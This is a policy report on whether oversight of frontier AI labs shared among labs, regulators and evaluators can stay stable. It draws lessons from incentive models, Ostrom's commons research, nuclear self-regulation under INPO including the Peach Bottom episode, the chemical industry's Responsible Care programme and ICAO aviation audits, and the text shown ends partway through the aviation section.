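# Can Oversight of Advanced AI by Many Labs, Regulators and Evaluators Stay Stable? Historical Cases and Conditions

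## What a multi-actor oversight arrangement is and what keeps it stable

In a multi-actor oversight arrangement, several organisations share the work of making rules, checking compliance and imposing sanctions, and they can disagree, act on their own or leave. Airlines, stockbrokers and nuclear power stations have worked under such arrangements for decades. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do too, though their arrangement is new, partly voluntary and still changing.

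Three kinds of actor take part. Frontier developers, or labs, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Regulators are government bodies with legal authority over those companies. Evaluators are outsiders who test a developer's models or examine its practices. Some are private and others are public, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models.

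These actors divide four jobs: setting standards, gathering information, judging compliance and imposing consequences. Suppose a rule forbids the release of any model that gives real help in making a biological weapon. A legislature or an industry body has to write the rule, and an evaluator has to test what the model can do. Somebody then decides whether the test results show a breach, and somebody must be able to block the release or fine the company. One organisation may do several of these jobs, but if any job is left undone, the others achieve little, as when a test shows a breach and nobody has the authority to act on it.

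### Stability and effectiveness

An arrangement is stable if it keeps its members and continues to perform its functions under pressure, including after a violation or a change of government. It is effective if it reduces the harm its founders meant it to reduce. A forum with no enforcement power can meet for fifty years without reducing harm, while a strict inspectorate can cut accidents sharply and still lose its budget after an election.

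Organisations of states often survive without achieving much. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) classifies international economic organisations since 1950 by their activity. About 52% were alive, meaning that they met at least once a year and made some progress towards their stated goals. About 10% were dead, and about 38% were "zombies", which kept their offices open and met occasionally but achieved little. Counting only closures would give a survival rate of about 90% and miss that roughly two in five of the survivors were barely working.

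Even the 52% is not a success rate, since a busy organisation may produce nothing of consequence. Gray (2026) makes this point in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* and adds that winding down can be right for a body that has finished its task, while a dormant body may preserve legal powers that governments later want to use again.

### How arrangements break

A party free-rides when it benefits from other people's restraint without doing its share. In frontier AI, restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe for everyone, including those who did not help. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that all lose their commercial stakes if any one of them causes a catastrophe. With three equal labs, each takes into account only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, because the rest falls on its rivals.

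Competition gives labs a separate reason to hurry. Moving faster improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and that would be true even if the lab bore all the risk itself. In Gan's calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule on how much computing power each lab puts into research would stretch that to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. These figures are illustrative, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of commercial competition in the model so that labs would choose to race at that speed.

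The direction of the results deserves more weight. In Gan's model, adding labs makes each lab race harder, and a lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals only partly match the slowdown. The White House accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six US companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in the model it does not change the incentive to race.

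Exit means escaping the rules by leaving, refusing to join, or moving to a laxer overseer or jurisdiction. One in six withdrawals from international organisations precedes the organisation's death, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* They argue that a single departure rarely ends an organisation, because the remaining members can adapt, but that organisations are in danger when several members leave and take funding and leadership with them. Companies can also win softer rules just by threatening to move, which a list of withdrawals would not record.

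Arrangements also fail when the politicians who support them lose interest. Gray's 2026 brief separates this from a shortage of staff or skill because the remedies differ. More money helps an inspectorate hire the engineers it lacks, but it doesn't help if governments no longer want the inspectorate to find problems.

Capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. The state can pay an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Stigler, an economist, thought that industries usually prefer control of entry to cash, because new firms would enter to share a subsidy. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator of the time, which had not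 let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. He also compared truck weight limits across 48 states in the early 1930s and found that they were tighter where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed hardest with trains.

Stigler's argument relies on the idea that a compact group of producers organises more easily than scattered consumers, which came from the economist Mancur Olson, according to the economics site ProMarket (2021). Stigler's conclusion goes too far, and an anniversary essay, also on ProMarket, puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Stigler conceded that some regulation plainly hurts the industry, but he treated such cases as exceptions.

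The narrower point about organisation and information fits AI well. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three features that make a sector prone to capture: fast technical change, an information gap between industry and regulator, and concentrated resources. It also describes how capture can happen quietly, when large firms offer their own internal practices as the standard for everyone, knowing that smaller competitors will struggle to comply. A captured arrangement can be very stable, because established firms have good reason to defend a regulator that keeps their rivals out.

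### When breaking the rules pays

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated an offence as a gamble that people take when its expected payoff beats their alternatives. For a firm that cares only about average returns, this gives a simple condition. The firm complies when

p × L > g

where p is the probability that an overseer detects the violation, L is the loss the firm then suffers, and g is its gain from violating. Take a gain of $100 million and a penalty of $600 million. If p = 0.2, the expected loss is $120 million and the firm complies. If p = 0.1, the expected loss is $60 million and the firm breaks the rule. The break-even point is a detection rate of one in six. An overseer stuck at one in ten would need a penalty of more than $1 billion.

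In this formula, doubling p has the same effect as doubling L. Becker showed that this is true only for people who are neutral about risk. People who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of conviction, while people who dislike it respond more to the size of the punishment. Penalties are also limited because a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

Detection rates are harder to raise than they seem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching any given deficiency is 8/20 × 0.8, or 0.32, in one audit. It rises to about 0.69 over three annual audits, but AI companies replace their products every few months.

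Inspectors' own incentives can weaken the effect of a large fine. Suppose checking takes effort and is rewarded only when it finds a violation. In equilibrium, the inspector checks just often enough to leave the firm indifferent between complying and cheating. If a check never misses a violation, the probability of checking is g/L. Raising the penalty from $600 million to $1.2 billion therefore lowers the rate of checking from one in six to one in twelve. The violation rate stays the same because it depends only on the effort of checking and the inspector's reward. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives a version of it for AI auditing but notes a dispute over how well it holds in repeated games and games with many players. If it holds even roughly, the inspector's reward for finding a violation matters as much as the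 fine.

### When rivals can restrain each other

Deterrence needs somebody with the power to punish. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines two governments without such an authority, each choosing whether to pause or advance its AI programme. Both would rather pause together than advance together, but if neither can monitor the other, each does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The paper models a single round of decisions, and repeated rounds can change which choice is better.

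Let T be the payoff from defecting while the other side cooperates, R the payoff to each when both cooperate, and P the payoff to each when both defect, with T > R > P. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the present one; it is low for a player who is impatient or expects the game to end soon. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. Cooperating for ever is worth R/(1 − δ). Defecting brings T now and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation therefore holds when

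δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. If an overseer imposes an expected penalty of 1 on a lone defector, T drops to 4 and the threshold falls to 1/3. That penalty is too small to deter anyone in a single round, where defecting still yields 4 against 3. Over repeated rounds, however, it makes the rivals' threat of retaliation sufficient for less patient players, so a weak regulator and watchful competitors can together prevent defection that neither could prevent alone.

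All this assumes that everyone sees a defection by the next round. If it stays hidden for two rounds, the defector collects T twice and the threshold without the penalty rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same effect in a richer model, where two profit-seeking firms risk a shared disaster once the leader's capabilities run ahead of safety research. The longer a firm can keep new capabilities internal, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder restraint becomes to sustain. In a middle range of risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, so firms with identical incentives may end up in either, depending on what each expects of the other.

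The number of firms matters a great deal when one failure is enough to cause the harm. If six firms each comply independently with probability 0.95, the probability that all six comply is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. A seventh firm lowers that to 70%. For all six to comply 95% of the time, each would need a compliance rate above 99%. Real firms' lapses are likely to cluster rather than occur independently, because the firms face the same market and watch each other.

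These models treat a violation as a plain fact, but a developer and an evaluator can read the same test result differently. A rule of permanent retaliation would then turn one honest misunderstanding into a lasting breakdown. The repeated game also has equal players who start each round afresh, whereas in a race, positions carry over from one round to the next. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Each round carried a prize of 4, and the final prize was 100. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe choices. The game is stylised, but it suggests that the strain on an agreement depends on the weakest competitor rather than the average one.

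### What lasting shared institutions had in common

Field research offers a check on the theory. In *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom describes years of work on common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, that many people share and any of them can overuse. Ostrom first looked for specific rules that led to success but gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. She found instead that broader regularities, which she called design principles, separated the long-lived systems from the failed ones. Three bear directly on oversight. The people who monitor use are users themselves or answer to users. Sanctions are graduated, starting very low and growing with repeated violations. Where a resource belongs to a larger system, governance works in nested levels.

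Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) tested the principles on 91 studies and 77 separate cases in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. Many case reports did not cover every principle, so the totals differ from row to row.

| Principle | Successes with / without it | Failures with / without it | Supporting cases per contrary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors are present | 32 / 3 | 10 / 18 | 3.8 |
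| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 / 2 | 1 / 8 | 11.7 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 / 4 | 7 / 12 | 2.3 |
| Nested levels | 27 / 4 | 13 / 7 | 2.0 |

Having monitors helped, but ten of the failed systems also had them. Almost none of the failed systems had monitors who were accountable to the users, though this finding is based on only nine failed cases. Nested levels had the weakest support of any principle in the review.

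Experiments suggest that people benefit from choosing their own rules. In laboratory games that Ostrom ran with colleagues, groups that could talk and adopted their own system of fines earned 90% of the best possible return. In a simulated forest experiment in Colombia, another team imposed a harvesting limit on villagers, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection in each round. Those villagers harvested more than others who had no rule but could talk to each other. An imposed rule with weak enforcement may be worse than none, because it displaces goodwill without deterring anyone.

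*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies Ostrom's principles to AI. A fishing village that causes overfishing also suffers from it, but most people exposed to harm from AI do not work for a lab. An evaluator that answered only to developers would technically satisfy Ostrom's monitoring principle, yet be captured in Stigler's sense. The principle is better read as requiring monitors to answer to those who bear the damage.

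### Seven older arrangements

Seven older fields have records long enough to test these ideas: self-policing in nuclear power and chemicals, civil aviation, securities brokers, company audits, merchant shipping, nuclear safeguards and the ozone treaty. In each, several organisations share the work of writing, checking and enforcing rules, someone can gain by cheating, and the history includes both failures and good years. They differ in who pays the inspector, how easily members can leave, and whether a private scheme has a backstop regulator, a government body that can step in with legal force.

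These cases are famous, which makes them a biased sample. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) found that 218 of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, or 39%, had ceased to exist by 2015, while scholars had mostly studied a handful of survivors. The counts from Cox and colleagues show how misleading it can be to study only successes. Among the successful systems, 93% had monitors who answered to users and 87% had nested levels, so the two features look about equally important. Among the failures, the shares were 11% and 65%, so having monitors who answer to users separates success from failure far better than having nested levels does.

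For that reason, the breakdowns within these seven fields are better evidence than the fields' age. AI governance researchers already draw on nuclear and aviation regulation, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) documents, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of its three analogues, finance, pharmaceuticals and aviation, matched AI one-to-one. The closest to a controlled comparison is between nuclear power and chemicals. Both industries began regulating themselves after notorious accidents, but only nuclear power backed its rules with real sanctions.

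## Nuclear power and chemicals: self-policing with and without sanctions

In March 1979, part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. In December 1984, gas leaking from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Both accidents hurt companies that had nothing to do with them, and both led American firms to write safety standards for their whole industry. The nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades every plant and can make a bad grade expensive. The chemical manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which had each company assess itself and did not require outside checks until the 2000s.

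### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island wanted strict government rules, but it also told the industry to police its own standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) described INPO's methods in detail in *Changing Business as Usual*, where it asked whether oil companies could copy INPO. At the time, INPO covered 104 reactors at 66 sites run by 26 utilities.

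INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors and another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers who joined for a single inspection and could not come from the utility under review. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and a week or two writing up its findings. Inspectors watched operators handle simulator exercises and looked at maintenance, training and management habits. They did not use a checklist, because INPO believed it would encourage box-ticking.

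Each site then received a grade from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites earned a 1, another 40 to 50% a 2, and most of the rest a 3 or 4. Only the utility's chief executive and site managers saw the report. INPO shared useful incidents with other plants through a private website, without naming the plant involved. Aviation's voluntary reporting schemes promise similar discretion.

Once a year INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and told them every site's grade. Anyone whose plant had a grade of 4 had to explain it on the spot. Claims Journal reported in 2010 that attendance was compulsory. It quoted Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, who always knew how the company's two nuclear units were doing but was less sure about its coal plants.

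Bad grades also cost utilities money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities own, covers damage to the plants themselves. Its staff could see INPO's grades, and it charged lower premiums to sites with top ratings. A utility that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and the oil spill commission expected that NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover. No utility had tried leaving. Federal rules require every site to carry this type of insurance, so leaving INPO, though membership was voluntary, could have put a utility's right to operate at risk.

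The final backstop was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can fine a utility or shut a reactor. INPO met the NRC four times a year to discuss trends and notified it of serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), counted only two occasions on which INPO had chosen to share its own assessment of a plant with the NRC. The sequence from private report to peer pressure to insurance premiums to regulator resembles the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in long-lived fisheries and irrigation systems.

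INPO's members fund it in proportion to the number of reactors they own. Its budget was $99 million in 2010, enough to pay its staff of about 400 at industry rates, which government inspectorates often cannot do. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has asked whether an inspector funded by the industry can be impartial.

### Why one plant's accident costs every owner

Utilities tolerate inspection by their peers partly because they share each other's losses. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the owner of a nuclear plant must pay for damage outside the site and spreads the cost across the industry. *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, a forum post on possible models for insuring AI developers, gives figures from about 2022. Each site carried $450 million of private insurance. If an accident cost more than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme had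 to contribute equally, up to about $131 million per reactor. Owners pay this second charge only after an accident.

If an accident caused $5 billion of damage, private insurance would pay the first $450 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors would split the remaining $4.55 billion, or about $48 million per reactor. A company with ten well-run reactors would owe about $480 million for an accident at another company's reactor.

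This second layer does little to make an owner careful, because the charge is the same for the reactor that caused the accident as for the other 94. It does give every owner a financial reason to worry about the other reactors. That incentive is limited, though, because the two layers together came to about $12.9 billion. Beyond that and a 5% surcharge, Congress would decide who pays.

The political consequences of an accident may matter more than the insurance. Three Mile Island halted nuclear development in the United States, and the 2011 Fukushima accident led Germany to close its reactors. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a history of INPO, describes an industry that united against the threat from its own unsafe utilities.

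### Peach Bottom

The best-documented test of INPO's power is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a confidential letter to the company's board. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO's inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the company's two top executives. The inspectors returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low", met both executives privately in April 1986, and sent a small team to check on progress. After another early inspection that October, INPO raised the grade to 4. The oil spill commission described a 5 as leading to a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for more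 than a year after receiving one.

The NRC was worried too. It criticized management's defensive attitude in its June 1986 assessment, and its chairman met Everett privately in November. Philadelphia Electric replaced some managers and wrote improvement plans, but the problems continued.

Outsiders working in the plant finally broke the pattern. In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric, which designed the reactors, to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers reported what they saw to management and, when that had no effect, went to the NRC. According to an internal NRC paper, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), the NRC received information in March 1987 that operators had slept on duty, played video games and at times left the control room area unattended. It checked the reports and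 ordered both reactors shut on 31 March. Witnesses later told the company's investigators of rubber-band fights and of one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

Philadelphia Electric blamed the operators. Its recovery plan of August 1987 treated the problem as confined to the plant, although INPO and a panel of industry advisers both told the company that the fault lay at headquarters. The NRC rejected the company's explanation at a public meeting in September. A spokesman for the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, called Zech's rebuke "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give" (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1987). INPO inspected again that month and returned the plant's rating to 5. When its team presented the results in October, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

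Pate went over Everett's head with a letter dated 11 January 1988. He called the operators' conduct an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable. He enclosed a copy for every director and asked the company to send others to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the top officials of the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February and Everett left in April, according to the *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert.

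### Who produced the change

The oil spill commission, drawing on Rees, presented this episode as how INPO won its authority. It said that INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to close the plant and that INPO's criticism then led to several executives losing their jobs. Pate's own letter does not support the claim that INPO prompted the closure. The papers that Austin forwarded attribute the shutdown to reports of sleeping operators, and the General Electric engineers took those reports to the NRC. Pate's chronology of INPO's earlier visits lists low standards and bad attitudes but no sleeping operators.

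The second part is more convincing, because Austin resigned about three weeks after the letter. But by then the reactors had been idle for ten months, and replacement electricity was costing the company about $5 million a month. The NRC had also rejected the company's explanation before Pate wrote. The NRC's *Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* (1988) credited the eventual reforms to "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations".

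The shutdown made it too expensive to carry on as before, and INPO told the directors in its letter whom to hold responsible. Pate asked for copies to go to the insurer, the co-owners and the regulator, which ended the confidentiality that had protected management. Rees, who conducted well over one hundred interviews, presented INPO as a powerful force for change. At Peach Bottom it was powerful after the NRC had closed the plant, but in the two years before that its efforts had only moved the grade from 5 to 4.

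Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the NRC fined the company $1.25 million, the largest fine in its history, and that the company decided not to contest it. By August 1988 the company put its losses from the shutdown at more than $90 million, over seventy times the fine. In Becker's terms, nearly all of the loss that could deter a utility came from the power to stop it operating.

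The NRC was sometimes reluctant to use that power. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a critique by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), takes its title from an NRC official's complaint in 1987, the year the agency closed Peach Bottom. The official thought the agency had given in to industry pressure and "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

### Davis-Besse and the secrecy objection

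The overseers saw trouble at Peach Bottom but could not get the company to act, while at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, they missed corrosion that went on for years. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the thick carbon steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the high-pressure cooling water. Both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant during those years, and the NRC had agreed to let the plant run into February 2002 before a full check. The operator later accepted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information about earlier inspections.

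A second inspector adds less protection than it seems to when both inspectors rely on information from the operator. If each misses a defect one time in five and their errors are independent, both miss it one time in 25. But if their errors come mostly from the same misleading records, both miss it close to one time in five.

INPO does not publish its grades, so outsiders cannot check whether low grades tend to come before trouble, or how many plants with good grades turned out to be dangerous. INPO defends this secrecy by arguing that plant staff speak more freely when their words will not appear in newspapers or lawsuits. Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed confidentiality among the sources of its members' accountability, along with tough language and insurance rates.

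Supporters can cite public figures showing that American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s, and that emergency shutdowns became much rarer. These figures show that plants became more reliable, which is related to safety but not the same, as Davis-Besse demonstrated. They also cannot separate INPO's effect from that of the NRC, which was inspecting the same plants. More generally, when almost a whole industry joins a scheme at once, no outsiders remain for comparison, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*

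INPO's secrecy therefore leaves its success unproven, though it doesn't show that INPO fails. Peach Bottom is another reason to take the secrecy objection seriously. Pate's letter became public only because it ended up in the NRC's files, and it contradicts the more flattering story that others kept telling. When Pennsylvania's governor wanted INPO's reports on the plant in 1988, the state had to issue a formal order, and the company appealed. Releasing grades after ten years or so would let researchers test them with little loss of candour.

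### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers better evidence, because many companies stayed outside its scheme, Responsible Care. Canadian firms devised the programme, and the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The association made the programme a condition of membership for its roughly 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output.

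The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. They specified procedures but not the results companies had to achieve. The pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste without giving a figure, so, as King and Lenox observed, a company could comply by saving paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment form. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

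Some scholars expected the programme to work anyway, because executives could shame laggards at meetings, as INPO's members did, and companies could learn cleaner methods from each other. Sceptics predicted that dirty companies would join to benefit from the reputation of clean ones, and that members would sign the codes without following them. A common label might even make it harder for outsiders to tell clean companies from dirty ones.

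King and Lenox tested these predictions by comparing the pollution records of members and non-members. Lenox told Duke's student newspaper that they used a sample of 1,500 chemical companies and adjusted for plant size and product type (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The whole industry was getting cleaner, but members were improving more slowly than non-members.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger read the result more cautiously. The slower improvement appeared in a model that did not account for why companies had joined. In a second model, which allowed for lasting differences between plants, membership had no statistically significant effect. But that estimate relied on the few plants whose membership status changed, and on poor output data. For example, a plant whose production fell by a fifth might have reported the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

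Their own study followed 2,735 plants, owned by 1,523 firms, from 1988 to 2001. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and divided by the number of employees, a rough substitute for output. Companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, and a company with a pollution problem may have more reason to do so. To separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining, they used facts about a company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a factory in New Jersey might push its owner to join, but should not directly change emissions at the owner's factory in Louisiana. If emissions in Louisiana change after such a push, membership is the likely cause.

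Members' plants did not reduce their pollution any more than similar plants outside the programme did. In several versions of the analysis, their toxic air pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9% relative to non-members' plants. The average plant was cutting that figure by 6% a year, so joining cancelled roughly a year of progress.

These results depend heavily on the statistical correction. Without it, members' pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year, compared with 2.6% for non-members. The correction assumes that cleaner methods do not spread between plants with the same owner, which is debatable because the programme was meant to spread them. The study includes tests of its method, but they cannot settle whether the correction is sound.

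The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), used a larger sample of 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) count it, along with King and Lenox, among the studies that found voluntary schemes "counter-productive at worst", but also cite studies that found them quite effective.

Accidents followed a different pattern. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found that membership made accidents less likely. This may be because an explosion harms the company's own plant and workers, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Shared advice may be enough when a company already has good reason to follow it.

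From 2005 the association required every member to be certified by an independent third party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of accidents at 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010. Certification made it harder for companies to claim progress that existed only on paper, though a certifier cannot close a plant. The pollution studies end in 2001, so their findings apply to the older programme, in which companies assessed themselves.

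The two industries differed in more than sanctions. In 2011 INPO monitored 26 utilities, which ran a few well-known reactor designs at fixed sites. The chemical association had many more members, which made different products and often competed with each other. The comparison gives good reason to doubt unverified promises to cut pollution, but it can't show how much of INPO's better reputation comes from its sanctions.

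### New reactor companies stay outside

Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO, but start-ups that want to build new kinds of reactor are straining this system. In April, Camacho (2026) reported in the E&E News article *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that nine companies were in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors. The government wanted their first reactors running by 4 July. Only one of the nine, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year, and several more said they might.

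INPO built its methods around large conventional plants, and many of the newcomers have never operated a reactor. They have not seen the savings that older members credit to INPO, so membership can look like more red tape. Insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price, which may later change the newcomers' minds.

The backstop is also changing, since the White House ordered a reform of the NRC on 23 May 2025. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a critical report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that the order is part of a wider push to speed up nuclear construction, driven partly by AI companies' demand for electricity. They warn that the push reduces the independence of nuclear regulators. The push also calls into question the long-standing principle that operators should keep radiation exposure as low as they reasonably can.

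The NRC now plans fewer inspections, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Aalo Atomics, one of the pilot companies, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

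## Civil aviation: shared standards, open reporting and delegated checks

INPO deals with power stations in one country, under one federal regulator. Airliners cross borders every day, so a passenger's safety depends partly on foreign governments. Countries addressed this by agreeing on minimum standards and then accepting each other's certificates.

The Chicago Convention of 1944 set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency with 193 member states. ICAO writes standards for matters such as pilot licensing, aircraft design and accident investigation. Each state puts them into national law, licenses its pilots and airlines, and certifies the aircraft its companies build. Other states must recognise those certificates as long as the issuing state meets the minimum standards. Manufacturers and airlines do much of the checking themselves by testing their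 own designs and inspecting their own aircraft. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) proposes similar layers for AI: industry standards, domestic regulation and international governance.

ICAO cannot fine a government or ground an airline. It relies on audits, and on what other countries do with the results.

### How audits put pressure on governments

ICAO has audited its members since 1999. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the audits cover a government's laws, staff and procedures, while the government is responsible for checking airlines and airports. Auditors mark a long list of questions as satisfactory or not, which produces a score for each state. At the end of 2024, the average was 67.7%, and 133 of the 187 states audited had scored 60% or more (ICAO, 2025). Governments scored lowest on following up problems (57%) and monitoring the companies they had licensed (63%).

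ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern" if a state's oversight is too weak to ensure that its industry follows the standards. According to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, this does not mean that any particular airline or aircraft is unsafe. At the end of 2024, nine concerns were open, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

In 2006, national aviation chiefs agreed to give the public access to audit summaries, despite strong reservations about how people would interpret them, and made release compulsory from March 2008 (Flight Safety Foundation, 2007). By mid-2008 every member had consented, although some published only a one-page chart (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). Security audits are still confidential because a list of weak points could help an attacker. INPO, by contrast, keeps even its safety grades confidential.

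Poor results matter because other countries can restrict access to their markets. Since 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has rated foreign governments' oversight, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add flights to the United States. ICAO raised a safety concern about Thailand in June 2015, and the FAA downgraded the country's rating that December. ICAO considered the concern resolved by 2017, but the FAA did not restore the rating until 2025.

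The European Union goes further and bans airlines. Its list, first published in 2006, covered 154 airlines in June 2026. Of these, 126 were listed because the governments of 16 countries supervised them inadequately, according to the press release reproduced in Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). A well-run airline can therefore lose access to the European market because its government supervises airlines poorly. This gives it a reason to want a stricter regulator at home, the opposite of what Stigler expected industries to want.

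Kyrgyzstan's airlines were on the EU Air Safety List for 20 years. To get the ban lifted, the country's regulator suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven active, as ch-aviation (2026) reported. The EU then removed the whole country from the list in June 2026. Passengers add to the pressure on listed airlines. In a survey described in the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), only 8% of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline, although only 12% check the list before flying.

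This pressure works only on states that want access. The EU and the United States had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, so Russia had little left to lose from an open safety concern. States can also put off an audit. They postponed ten of ICAO's safety activities between 2022 and 2024, and ICAO has since adopted an escalation procedure for such cases that can end in a declared safety concern.

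ICAO's own capacity is limited too. It carried out 36 full audits in those three years. At that pace, auditing all 187 states would take more than 15 years, although shorter visits and document reviews fill some of the gap. ICAO also depends on voluntary contributions of experts and money from the member governments it audits.

Fatal accidents have fallen since the audits began, even though traffic has grown. ICAO compared the actual number with a projection that held the accident rate at the lowest level recorded between 1975 and 1999. This comparison favors the audits because the projection leaves out anything else that would have made flying safer after 1999. ICAO credits several efforts by governments and industry, including the audits.

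### Reports that the enforcer does not hold

An audit can show whether a regulator employs enough inspectors, but it can't reveal pilots' recent mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

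The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts them from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for details. They then remove anything that identifies the person, send warnings to the FAA or others who can fix the problem, and add the report to a public database.

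The FAA has promised not to use these reports as evidence against the people who file them. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension under certain conditions. The violation must have been unintentional and must not reveal a lack of competence. The reporter must have filed within ten days and had no FAA violation in the previous five years. Reports of accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA passes them on with names attached.

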